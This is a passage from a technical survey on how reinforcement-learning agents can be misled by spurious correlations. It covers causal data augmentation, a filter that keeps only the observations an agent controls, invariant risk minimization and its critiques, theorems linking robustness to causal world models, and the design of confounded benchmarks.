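3. In each selected state s_t, it picks one number i at random. It then searches a sample of other states for the state s_k that maximises (difference in i)² / (sum of squared differences in all the other numbers), and copies the value of i from s_k into s_t.
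4. A learned model predicts the reward and the next state that would follow from the altered state and the original action.
5. SAC updates the policy on the mixture of real and altered transitions.

For example, suppose the state is brightness 0.9, traffic 0.8 and speed 0.5, and the algorithm picks brightness. A night-time state with brightness 0.1, traffic 0.1 and speed 0.5 scores 0.64 / 0.49 = 1.31. A daytime state with brightness 0.8, traffic 0.7 and speed 0.3 scores only 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2. The algorithm copies the brightness of 0.1 from the night-time state, which produces a busy road at night.

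Step 4 is necessary because the recorded next state is still bright. The model's causal graph is a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each number in the state and action and a column for each number to predict. A one lets that input contribute to that prediction. The model processes each input separately before applying the table, so information from one input can't reach a prediction through another. Training penalises ones, which encourages the model to drop inputs it doesn't need. If the current traffic is enough to predict the traffic a moment later, the model should learn to drop brightness from that prediction.

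The researchers plotted the altered data for a task in which green cubes are always on the left of a table and red ones on the right. When they used the causal graph to alter the data, both colours appeared on both sides and the cubes followed realistic paths. Without the graph, the colours were mixed but the positions no longer matched the original data.

Swapping can also break a real causal link. If a state lists both a car's position and its distance from the car ahead, changing only one produces a state that can't occur. *Seeing Is Not Believing* acknowledges that this sometimes lowers performance and leaves the problem to future work. In *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) use a more cautious rule, swapping only features that a learned causal graph marks as having no effect on the reward. They designed it to speed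 up learning, and it can't separate two correlated features that both matter.

### Eight tasks and two kinds of correlation

The researchers built eight tasks, four in the Carla driving simulator and four in Robosuite, a simulator for robot arms. Half have a distraction correlation, which links a relevant feature to an irrelevant one. The agent can avoid being misled by ignoring the irrelevant feature. The other half have a composition correlation, which links two relevant features. Ignoring either would ruin the policy, so the agent has to handle combinations of the two that it has never seen.

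The table shows the reward in the shifted environment, scaled so that 1 is what ordinary SAC gets on the same task in the training environment. The second-to-last column shows the best result on each task from six other methods the researchers tested.

| Task | Training | Shifted test | SAC | Best of six others | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Distraction** | | | | | |
| Brightness | Busy by day, empty in the evening | Reversed | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
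| CarType | Trucks slow, motorcycles fast | Reversed | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Lift | Green cube on left, red on right | Reversed | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | Direction of the dirt matches the cube's side | Reversed | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| **Composition** | | | | | |
| Behavior | The other car always accelerates | It slows down and blocks | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | Pedestrians cross on green | They cross on red | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
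| Stack | Cube and plate on the same side | Opposite sides | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Door | Handle low on a near door, high on a far one | Reversed | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

On Door, SAC lost 92% of its usual reward, and RSC-SAC lost about 40%. RSC-SAC scored between 0.92 and 1.06 in the training environments, so its robustness came with little loss of reward there, although it learned more slowly. Among the competing methods, Gupta and colleagues' method did best on Crossing and CarType. It deliberately samples transitions the agent is unsure about.

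Some standard robust methods did worse than SAC, which has no robustness training, so preparing an agent for one kind of change can evidently leave it worse prepared for another. After the shift, SAC scored 0.81 on Crossing, while the two versions trained with noisy states scored 0.47 and 0.60. A third method, which trains against an adversary that corrupts the agent's observations, scored 0.61. On CarType, SAC scored 0.63 and the same three methods scored 0.53, 0.39 and 0.52. All three were already weaker than SAC before the shift, scoring between 0.78 and 0.90 on the two tasks, which explains part of the gap. On Crossing their scores also fell more than SAC's, but on CarType only one method's score did.

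The reverse comparison was less one-sided. With a little random noise on Lift, RSC-SAC scored 0.94, close to the 0.96 of a method trained to handle such noise. With ten times as much noise, RSC-SAC scored 0.44 and plain SAC scored 0.46.

Ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, help explain the results. On Behavior, the score fell from 1.02 to 0.51 without the causal graph and to 0.41 without the learned model. Without the swap it was 0.66, still far above SAC's 0.13, so more than half of the improvement over SAC didn't depend on recombining states. Behavior is an odd example of a correlation between features, because the test mainly changes how another driver reacts. On Crossing, removing any one part lowered the score by at most 0.17.

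The researchers also tested whether a preference for few inputs could explain the robustness by adding a penalty on the first layer of weights in ordinary SAC. The penalty helped with distraction correlations but not with composition correlations, as expected if the policy needs both features.

The share of altered data also matters, and anything from 20% to 70% worked. At 1% the agent behaved like ordinary SAC, and above 80% it did badly even in the training environment. The researchers attribute the poor performance above 80% to an overly conservative policy, though training mostly on a model's predictions about patched-together states could also hurt performance on its own.

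### Finding out what the agent controls

Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, use the agent's own actions as an experiment on its observations. Their method, interventional boundary discovery, identifies the numbers that the agent's actions can affect and hides all the others from the policy. A number o is within the agent's sphere of influence if, for some action value u and some delay h,

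P(o_{t+h} | do(a_t = u)) ≠ P(o_{t+h})

The test takes place before training:

1. The agent plays 80 episodes of 200 steps with smoothly varying actions that depend slightly on what it observes.
2. It plays another 80 episodes from the same starting conditions, choosing every action at random.
3. For each number in the observation, the method calculates the average change over 1, 5 and 10 steps in every episode, and a t-test compares the two sets of episodes.
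4. The method keeps the numbers that clearly differ, using a correction that aims to hold the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

This takes 32,000 steps, compared with 300,000 for training the policy.

Random actions are necessary because a hidden cause can make a sensor reading look controllable when the agent has no effect on it. Suppose a hidden signal C drives both the agent's actions and a sensor, each with random noise a tenth the size of C. The action moves a joint, with noise as large as C. The action then has a correlation of 0.99 with the sensor but only 0.71 with the joint, so a filter that ranks by association ranks the sensor above the joint. If the agent instead picks its actions at random, with the same spread as before, the sensor's correlation drops to zero and the joint's stays at 0.71.

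More elaborate filters based on prediction can make the same mistake. One kind checks whether knowing the action improves a forecast of the next observation. It does improve the forecast of the sensor, because the action carries information about C. Another kind tries to infer the action from the observations before and after it, and the sensor helps with this because it also carries information about C.

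Liu and colleagues tested this by adding 12 sensor readings to three simulated control tasks. In different versions, a hidden signal disturbed the actions, drove the new readings, did both or did neither. The table gives each filter's F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect filter and falls when a filter keeps numbers that don't belong or drops numbers that do.

| Filter | Neither | Actions only | Readings only | Both |
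|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Working out the action | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Association with the action | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Forecast improved by the action | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

With both links active, the association filter accepted an average of 8.5 of the 12 false readings. The disturbed actions alone caused some of its decline, lowering its score by 0.20 even when the readings were unrelated to them. The forecasting filter did badly in every version, so confounding can't be its main problem. Liu and colleagues only scored the filters and did not train policies on these observations.

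They trained policies in 12 other settings with 6, 50 or 100 irrelevant readings. Some of these readings imitated the statistics of real ones, and others drifted during the episode, but none shared a hidden cause with the actions. The table shows average returns for some of these settings.

| Task | Real + irrelevant readings | No filter | Association filter | Random-action filter | Real readings only |
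|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 24 + 50 | 902 | 129 | 792 | 785 |
| Walker | 24 + 100 | 414 | 87 | 842 | 785 |
| Cheetah | 17 + 50 | 113 | 38 | 479 | 472 |
| Reacher | 6 + 50 | 12 | 12 | 929 | 925 |
| Finger | 9 + 50 | 365 | 1 | 587 | 775 |
| Hopper | 15 + 50 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Liu and colleagues count 11 of the 12 settings as ones where their method's policy matches a policy that receives only the real readings, including Hopper, where both policies fail. The association filter often did worse than no filter, even though the researchers gave it the number of readings to keep, which they did not give their own method.

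On Reacher with 50 irrelevant readings, the filter that infers the action chose two irrelevant readings among its six, and the return was only 28. Because the filter could choose only six, it left out two real readings. Their absence is a more likely cause of the low return than the presence of the two irrelevant ones, which Liu and colleagues blame. With 100 irrelevant readings, their own filter kept all six real ones and about one irrelevant one, and the return was still 907.

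The irrelevant readings behave the same way in testing as in training. The unfiltered agents fail because they can't learn well from so many inputs in 300,000 steps, whereas the agents in the eight driving and manipulation tasks fail because a correlation has changed. The method should still help against some false cues. In Lift, for instance, it would hide the cube's colour, since no action changes it. It wouldn't help in Stack, where the positions of both the cube and the plate matter.

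The filter would also hide things an agent needs to see but can't control, such as a traffic light when driving. This problem didn't arise in the experiments, where every uncontrollable reading was irrelevant by design. The filter also relies on random actions having a noticeable effect. In a task like Lift, random movements may rarely touch the cube, so the filter could hide the cube's position.

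The standard test also missed some effects of actions because of the statistic it used. When Liu and colleagues added readings whose average level responded to actions but whose step-to-step changes didn't, the test detected at most 7% of them. Combining it with a second test, on the average level, detected them all.

### From lists of numbers to images

RSC-SAC needs a separate number for each feature, and the experiments used only states in that form. In a camera image, brightness and traffic affect the same pixels, so RSC-SAC can't swap either feature until a network has separated them. The usual way to separate features is to make them statistically independent, which doesn't work when they are correlated in the training data.

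Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this requirement with a weaker one, that two features be independent given the previous value of one of them and the agent's last action. In their tests, the agent controlled one of two bodies that needed different policies. One body was blue in 95% of episodes and the other was green in 95%, until the researchers reversed the colours. Adding their method to the base algorithm raised the average return immediately after such changes by 77%, but made the algorithm take 67% longer to run. Colour was the only false cue they tested.

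Later work covers robot policies that take both images and instructions. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained policies on two groups of simulated tasks, one filmed from the left and the other from the right, and then swapped the camera positions. After the swap, a standard policy never completed the task it was told to do. In 73% of attempts, it did a task from the group that had been filmed from that camera position in training.

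Their remedy first trains one network to recognise the same scene under different viewpoints, backgrounds and lighting, and another to recognise those visual conditions across different scenes. The policy then learns to predict the first network's description of the near future and is penalised for encoding the visual conditions. Success after the swap rose to 58%, and the share of attempts at the wrong task fell to 5%. Varied images alone were not enough, since a control policy that had the same images but predicted an ordinary description of the future still had no successes and did the wrong task 65% of the time.

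On a real robot, with a false link between camera position and target colour, the method raised the success rate from 29.7% to 80.2%. A simpler version that didn't predict the future reached 83.3%, so most of the gain probably came from learning to ignore the visual conditions. Prediction helped a little when the researchers changed the lighting or background. Both versions require someone to decide in advance which visual changes are irrelevant. The method doesn't cover false cues in the wording of instructions or the layout of objects.

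Another approach is to change the data. *CUPID* (2025) estimates how each demonstration affects a robot's success and removes the harmful ones. In one real-world task, the robot had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion usually occurred with a particular background colour. After the method removed half the demonstrations, including many that showed horizontal pulls against white, the robot succeeded in 84% of tests against a white background.

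Some work on robust vision does not address hidden causes. In *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) add noise to a network's internal representation of the image, along the directions in which it varied most during training. This helps when backgrounds or textures change. But if brightness and traffic always rose together in training, one of those directions may represent both, and adding noise along it would again change both together. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) separates relevant from irrelevant features partly by predicting how the environment will change, which is the kind of evidence that misled the filters in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

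Whether a feature is relevant can also change from moment to moment. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) gives the example of shadows, which are often unimportant but can sometimes indicate how an object is positioned. Its method alters images in ways that shouldn't affect the right action, finds the alterations that change a trained policy's behavior anyway, and selects new training examples from those.

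## What robustness to false cues requires of an agent

The remedies described so far all needed something other than more data of the same kind. For example, CoinRun agents needed levels in which the coin had moved, and the filter that finds what an agent controls needed random actions. The general reason is that two environments can produce exactly the same observations and still require different actions.

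### Two rooms that look alike

Give the agent in the lamp room a free switch that lights the lamp. The room has one of two SCMs:

- Common cause: the original wiring, in which the hidden power supply drives both the lamp and the reward.
- Direct cause: the lamp is lit with probability 1/2, and a light sensor beside it controls the reward. The reward matches the lamp except in a random 26% of rounds.

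| | Common cause | Direct cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reward when the lamp happens to be lit | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Chance of reward when the lamp happens to be dark | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Chance of reward when the agent lights the lamp | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Average gain from leaving the switch alone and opening the door when the lamp is lit | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Average gain from lighting the lamp and opening the door every time | −0.10 | 0.14 |

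An agent that never touches the switch gets the same data in both rooms, however long it stays, so it can't learn from those data whether to start using the switch. Using it would double the agent's gains in one room and turn them into losses in the other. If the agent lit the lamp by hand in about fifty rounds, it would almost certainly learn whether to use the switch.

Records from a varied environment can also show whether the lamp causes the reward or the two share a common cause. Suppose a timer in a second room sets the lamp in half the rounds, independently of everything else. If there is a common cause, a lit lamp now comes with a reward only 62% of the time. If the lamp is a direct cause, the figure is still 74%, because the sensor responds to the light whatever turned it on. This inference assumes the second room differs only in how the lamp gets lit. If the sensor had also been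 replaced, the comparison couldn't distinguish the two explanations.

### Learning by invariance

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this comparison into a training method, usually called IRM. An environment here means data collected under one set of conditions, such as in one hospital or country. The method keeps only features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every training environment.

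The predictor has two parts. A representation Φ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Write Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e. The objective is

min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier applied to Φ has a lower loss than w

Without the second line, this is ordinary training on all the data. The second line requires one classifier to be the best possible in each environment separately. The lamp meets this requirement when it is a direct cause, but not when there is a common cause, because the best estimate for a lit lamp is then 0.74 in one room and 0.62 in the other.

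Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical example. X₁ is random with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ therefore causes Y, which causes X₂. The task is to predict Y, and the training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20.

| Inputs | Best weights, σ² = 10 | Best weights, σ² = 20 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
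| X₂ only | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the first predictor has the same weights in both environments, but it is far less accurate in both. Its advantage appears when something else controls X₂. If somebody fixes X₂ at a million, the other two predictors are wrong by nearly a million, while the first is unaffected.

Minimising the loss in the worst training environment doesn't find the invariant predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the worst-case solution also solves a weighted version of ordinary training, so it still relies mainly on X₂. It is robust to values of σ² between 10 and 20, whereas the invariant predictor has the right weights for any value.

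The constraint has no effect if there is only one environment. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) points out that the definition then reduces to minimising the ordinary training loss. Splitting one dataset into two random halves doesn't help either, because both halves follow the same distribution.

Choosing the best classifier for every candidate representation is too expensive for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation called IRMv1:

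min over Φ of Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

Φ is now the whole predictor, and w is a single number that multiplies its output. If scaling the output up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the slope of that loss with respect to w isn't zero, and the training objective adds a penalty. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests its method, IRM, on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The label shows whether the digit is below five, but is wrong for 25% of images. Each colour is paired with one label, and the pairing holds for 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, where a perfect predictor that ignored colour would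 get 75% in both.

### Why the agent must know which data came from where

Machine-learning researchers routinely shuffle their data. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the makers of the standard digit dataset carefully mixed digits from different writers, which removed the information about what stays stable across writers.

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this information is necessary. In its example, two features X₁ and X₂ and a label Y are all binary, and half the data come from each of two environments. In process A, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. In process B, X₂ causes Y and Y causes X₁. The table shows how often each feature agrees with Y.

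| | Process A: X₁ → Y → X₂ | Process B: X₂ → Y → X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, first / second environment | 75% / 75% | 80% / 70% |
| X₂, first / second environment | 80% / 90% | 85% / 85% |
| X₁, pooled | 75% | 75% |
| X₂, pooled | 85% | 85% |

Processes A and B produce identical pooled data, with each combination appearing equally often in both. Anyone who knows which examples came from which environment can see that X₁ is the stable feature in process A and X₂ in process B. Without that knowledge, every learning algorithm gives the same answer for both processes and is wrong for at least one. Lin and colleagues prove that any pooled data in which the unstable features are related to the label could also have come from a process with different stable features.

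Some methods try to infer the environments. One such method, EIIL, scored 67.2% in the test on Colored MNIST, about as well as IRM with the true environments. Lin and colleagues then built a version in which the colour determined the label and the digit was the false cue. EIIL scored 17.8% on this version, while IRM scored 84.7%. EIIL had succeeded on the first dataset because its built-in assumption about which feature was the false cue happened to be correct. Lin and colleagues suggest recording easily collected extra information with each example, such as its time or location, and derive the conditions under which that is enough.

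An agent that learns as it goes can use the order of its experiences to help tell false cues from reliable ones. Javed, White and Bengio (2020), in *Learning Causal Models Online*, trained a learner on a stream of coloured digits in which the colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in some stretches and 90% in others. Stretches averaged about 10,000 steps, and nothing marked where one ended. The learner adjusted its weights after each example, so the weights on the colours kept drifting while those on the digits settled. The algorithm tracked the variance of each weight and gradually switched off the features whose weights varied most. After a million steps, the researchers tested it on familiar data and on data in which the colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

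| Method | Familiar data | Colour reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online learning | 85% | 10% |
| IRM penalty on the latest example | 85% | 10% |
| IRM penalty on a shuffled store of past examples | 85% | 10% |
| IRM with the stretches labelled | 75% | 75% |
| Tracking the variance of the weights | 75% | 75% |

When Javed and colleagues stored 500,000 examples and computed the variances from random draws, the measure no longer singled out the colours. In a shuffled stream, the colour agrees with the label about 85% of the time throughout, so nothing causes its weight to drift. Many reinforcement learning agents, including DQN, also learn from random draws out of a store of past experience, which makes learning more stable but discards the order that could have exposed the false cue.

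In a version with images, the researchers also fixed the agreement at 85% throughout training. Invariance can expose only cues whose reliability has already varied, so the algorithm kept using the colour, which was right given the evidence it had. It scored 84% on familiar data and 14% after the reversal.

### Why the penalty often fails

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found that IRM needs more environments than there are independent false cues, assuming unlimited data and features that combine linearly.

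Suppose a lamp and a buzzer both accompany the reward. In the first room the lamp's signal has strength 3 and the buzzer's has strength 1, and in the second room the strengths are reversed. Both signals are equally noisy. Each cue alone is unstable, but their sum has strength 4 in both rooms, so a single classifier for the sum is optimal in both and satisfies the IRM constraint. A third room with strengths 2 and 1 would rule out the sum and every other combination. With thousands of possible false cues, as in photographs, the agent would need thousands of environments. If there are too few, the best solution to the IRM objective always uses the false cues, because they lower the training loss.

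Their result for nonlinear features is worse. They construct a predictor that has a tiny penalty because it ignores the false cues on almost all the training data, but it uses those cues on inputs unlike any in training. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves just like a predictor from ordinary training, and its accuracy can fall almost to zero if the cues reverse. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on the objective, but not that training will find it.

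Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a fault in the approximation. In their example, one cue disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. A second cue disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. The table shows the squared loss, which is 0.5 for a model that always predicts zero.

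| | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a linear classifier, which IRMv1 approximates | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The linear version did worse in the test than ordinary training. Its predictor was slightly too confident when the two cues agreed and not confident enough when they disagreed. The method only checks whether scaling every output by the same number would help, and these errors cancel under that check, so the predictor incurs no penalty. All three predictors still choose the same label for every input, so in this example the errors affect confidence but not accuracy. Kamath and colleagues add that the method is very sensitive to sampling, since even a truly invariant relation looks slightly different in two finite datasets.

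Later results are mostly consistent with these criticisms. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) compares methods designed for new environments, including IRM, and reports that most do about as well as ordinary training on a benchmark of realistic shifts. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) found that IRMv1 doesn't reliably achieve invariance. *DivIL* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which the penalty also removes stable features. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, concedes that the evidence that it was better than ordinary training was limited. He still defends invariance as the right standard and considers the lack of a method for choosing the environments a central obstacle. His view seems right, because comparing environments can reveal a false cue, as the two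 rooms show, but the penalty is an unreliable way to make a network use the comparison.

### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

IRM tries to make a predictor robust without giving it a model of how the environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that this can't succeed in general if the agent has to cope with enough different shifts. Their theorem has five premises:

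1. A causal graph, with a probability for each variable given its direct causes, describes the environment. It includes every common cause, whether or not the agent can observe it.
2. The agent makes one decision, which doesn't affect the rest of the environment. Predicting a label is an example, as is opening the door in the lamp room.
3. The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment.
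4. A shift changes one or more variables by a rule that ignores the other variables, for instance by fixing a value or reversing it. Random mixtures of such changes also count, as does hiding an observation from the agent.
5. The agent knows which shift has occurred, and its regret is at most δ after every possible shift.

For almost all environments that meet these conditions, the agent's policy determines an approximate causal model of everything that influences its reward. The exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the reward but never its average. The errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ while δ is small, and an optimal policy determines the model exactly. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret after any of these shifts.

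The proof works by finding the shifts at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a researcher wants to learn how often a reward appears when somebody lights the lamp, but can observe only whether the agent opens the door. The researcher hides the lamp and tells the agent that somebody will either light it, with probability q, or put a reward behind the door by hand. Opening the door still lowers the agent's score by 0.6, so an optimal agent opens it only if the chance of a reward is above 0.6.

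With a common cause, that chance is 0.5q + (1 − q), which falls to 0.6 when q reaches 0.8. The agent therefore opens the door for values of q below 0.8 and leaves it shut above. A researcher who sees this switch, and calls the unknown probability v, can solve

0.8v + 0.2 = 0.6

and gets v = 0.5. With a direct cause, the agent would open the door even at q = 1. The researcher would then replace the guaranteed reward with a guaranteed empty room, and the agent would start opening the door at q = 0.81, which gives v = 0.74. Similar questions about other variables and combinations of them reveal the rest of the model, including its arrows.

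If the agent is allowed a regret of 0.02, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.76 and q = 0.84, since the two choices are almost equally good in that range. The researcher's estimate of v could then be anything from 0.47 to 0.52. Errors of this size can hide weak causal links.

"Learned a causal model" here means only that the model can be worked out from the policy. The theorem doesn't show that the network stores the model in a recognisable form or uses it to reason, or that training will produce such an agent. If the training data fit both lamp rooms equally well, no algorithm can use the data to learn a policy that copes with every shift in both rooms.

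The result assumes that an agent has low regret after every mixture of changes to every variable. No benchmark comes close to testing that, so the result implies little about an agent that has passed a handful of tests. An agent may pass a test with reversed colours, for example, just by ignoring colour. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer shifts to imply partial causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much.

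The theorem's third premise fails if the door has a clear window. An agent that looks through the window can cope with any rewiring of the lamp without knowing anything about the wiring. Its best policy never changes, so the theorem doesn't apply. An agent needs a causal model when it has to infer the outcome from indirect evidence. In Richens and Everitt's example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment, and can't experiment on them first.

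### Many goals instead of many shifts

A second theorem covers agents whose actions change the environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

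The policy then determines an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and an optimal agent, the bound is 0.10 when n = 51 and 0.05 when n = 201. For an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could, the bound is 0.10 when n = 101. The proof again uses the agent's choices, here between two incompatible goals. No such estimate is possible for an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, because its policy need not contain any information about these probabilities.

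This theorem doesn't imply that a general agent is robust to false cues. It assumes that the agent observes the full state and that the probabilities never change. The model it recovers predicts the results of the agent's own actions in that environment, whereas the 2024 theorem recovers causal relations among all the relevant variables, including ones the agent never sees. An agent could therefore be excellent at thousands of goals in one building and still fail after an electrician rewires the building.

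### What it costs to ignore a cue

An agent should often use more than the causes of an outcome, even though using only those causes would keep it safe from false cues. Lange and Kording argue that causal relations are only one part of useful knowledge. A person's concept of a bicycle, for instance, includes what bicycles usually look like as well as what they do.

With a common cause, an agent that ignores the lamp has no reason to open any door and gains nothing. Following the lamp gains 0.07 per round for as long as the wiring stays the same. If the wiring is reversed, following the lamp loses 0.17 per round. Let p be the chance that the agent faces reversed wiring and can't detect it. Following the lamp is better on average if

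0.07(1 − p) − 0.17p > 0

which holds when p is below about 29%. The same calculation for the coloured digits gives a stricter limit. Using the colour raised accuracy from 75% to 85% on familiar data and lowered it from 75% to 10% after the reversal, so ignoring the colour is better if more than about 13% of future data are reversed.

A non-causal cue can be useful even when the agent has some access to the cause. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) shows that a linear predictor gives no weight to non-causal features when its measurements of the causal ones are perfect, but uses them when those measurements are noisy. Suppose the door has a foggy window that gives the wrong impression 30% of the time. An agent that relies on the window alone gains 0.05 per round, while one that opens the door only when the window suggests a reward and the lamp is lit gains 0.08.

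An agent loses nothing by ignoring the lamp if the window is clear, because the lamp then adds no information. Otherwise, the agent should ignore the lamp when the expected harm from a change in the correlation outweighs the gains from using the lamp until then. Training can make an agent too cautious, as may have happened when RSC-SAC altered more than 80% of its data. Even when a correlate is too risky to act on, the agent can use it to choose which experiment to try first.

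Whether the agent should follow the lamp also depends on whether it can notice a change in the wiring. Each time it opens a door, it learns whether the lamp was right. After a reversal, it would find about 5 rewards behind the next 20 doors instead of 15, which is enough evidence for it to stop following the lamp. It would lose about 7 points on those 20 doors, as much as it gains from following the lamp for 100 rounds. If the wiring rarely changes, the agent should follow the lamp and keep checking the results. If opening a single wrong door could destroy the agent, checking afterwards can't protect it, so it should leave the door shut unless it has better evidence than the lamp.

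## Building a misleading environment that tests the right thing

Testing whether an agent can cope with rewired lamps requires a world in which the obvious reading of the evidence is wrong but the agent can still find the right one. The builder draws a hidden SCM, plants a false cue, sets its strength, decides what the agent may observe and change, checks that the agent can find the truth within its budget, and scores the answer against the SCM. A mistake at any step can invalidate the test.

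*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) contains 27 families of such worlds, with 178 difficulty levels. In most of them, an agent runs experiments under a budget and then commits to an answer, which a program checks against the hidden truth. In one family, causal intervention, one of the tasks is to find the direct causes of a variable in a hidden structural causal model (SCM).

### Drawing the hidden model

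A program usually draws the SCM at random so that an agent can't have memorised the answer, but the generated data can still reveal it. Suppose each unit of X adds 0.8 to Y, each unit of Y adds 0.8 to Z, and every variable has independent noise with variance 1. The variances of X, Y and Z are then 1, 1.64 and 2.05, so an agent can find the causal order by sorting the variables by variance, without any causal reasoning. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) simulated 1,000 random graphs with 30 variables each and found that variance tended to rise quickly along the causal order, even when all the direct effects were fairly weak. Rescaling every variable to the same variance removes this clue.

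Names can also leak the answer, because a language model has already learned a lot about cause and effect. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) simulates organisms with 20 genes, all with invented names. Lorup uses ordinary words but tells the agent they carry no information, and leaves out famous puzzles whose solutions may be in a model's training data.

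### Setting the strength of the cue

A false cue has to be strong enough to change somebody's decision. Rovai (2026), in *CIVeX*, built a benchmark in which a program decides whether a language-model agent may carry out an action, such as adding an index to a database. The program sees logs of earlier cases. With a single hidden factor U, and leaving out constants, the SCM is

P(T = 1) = sigm(γU)

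Y = θT + βU + noise

T is 1 if somebody took the action, Y is the outcome, and θ is the true effect, which the designer chooses. The function sigm turns any number into a probability. Comparing logged cases with and without the action gives θ plus a bias, which is β times the difference in average U between the two groups.

For harmful actions, γ and β are both positive, so people mostly acted when things were about to go well anyway. For beneficial actions, they have opposite signs, so the action looks worse than it is. Each action name is harmful in about half of its cases, so an agent can't get the answer from the name alone.

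Raising γ and β together gradually increases the confounding. If U follows a standard normal distribution and the true effect is −3, the effect estimated from the logs is about −2.8 when both are 0.5, −1.4 when both are 1.5 and +0.3 when both are 2.5. Until the sign flips, somewhere between 2 and 2.5, the hidden factor distorts the size of the estimated effect without changing the decision.

Rovai's results show the same pattern. The table compares Rovai's method, CIVeX, with PolicyGate, a simple rule that relies on the association in the logs. Wrongful actions are harmful actions that the rule approved, shown as a share of all cases.

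| Strength | PolicyGate: wrongful actions | PolicyGate: score | CIVeX: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0% | +2.75 | +2.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | +2.75 | +2.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | +2.65 | +2.24 |
| 2.0 | 5.1% | +1.92 | +2.24 |
| 2.5 | 30.5% | −0.42 | +2.24 |
| 3.0 | 44.1% | −1.68 | +2.24 |
| 3.5 | 45.6% | −1.80 | +2.24 |
| 4.0 | 45.6% | −1.80 | +2.24 |

A program that knows the true effects scores +2.75, and one that refuses every action scores +0.98. A builder who stopped at a strength of 1.0 would therefore have concluded that reading the logs naively is as good as knowing the true effects, and better than CIVeX. The rate of wrongful actions levels off at 45.6% because PolicyGate was by then approving nearly all actions, and about 45% of them are harmful.

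CIVeX approved no harmful action at any confounder strength, but much of this consistency comes from the benchmark's design. Every method receives the correct causal graph, which shows whether a hidden confounder is present. When one is, CIVeX can request an experiment, and the benchmark supplies data from an idealised randomised trial. Neither the graph nor the random assignment depends on the confounder's strength. When Rovai removed the option to experiment, CIVeX scored no better under strong confounding than a policy of refusing every action.

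### What the agent may see and change

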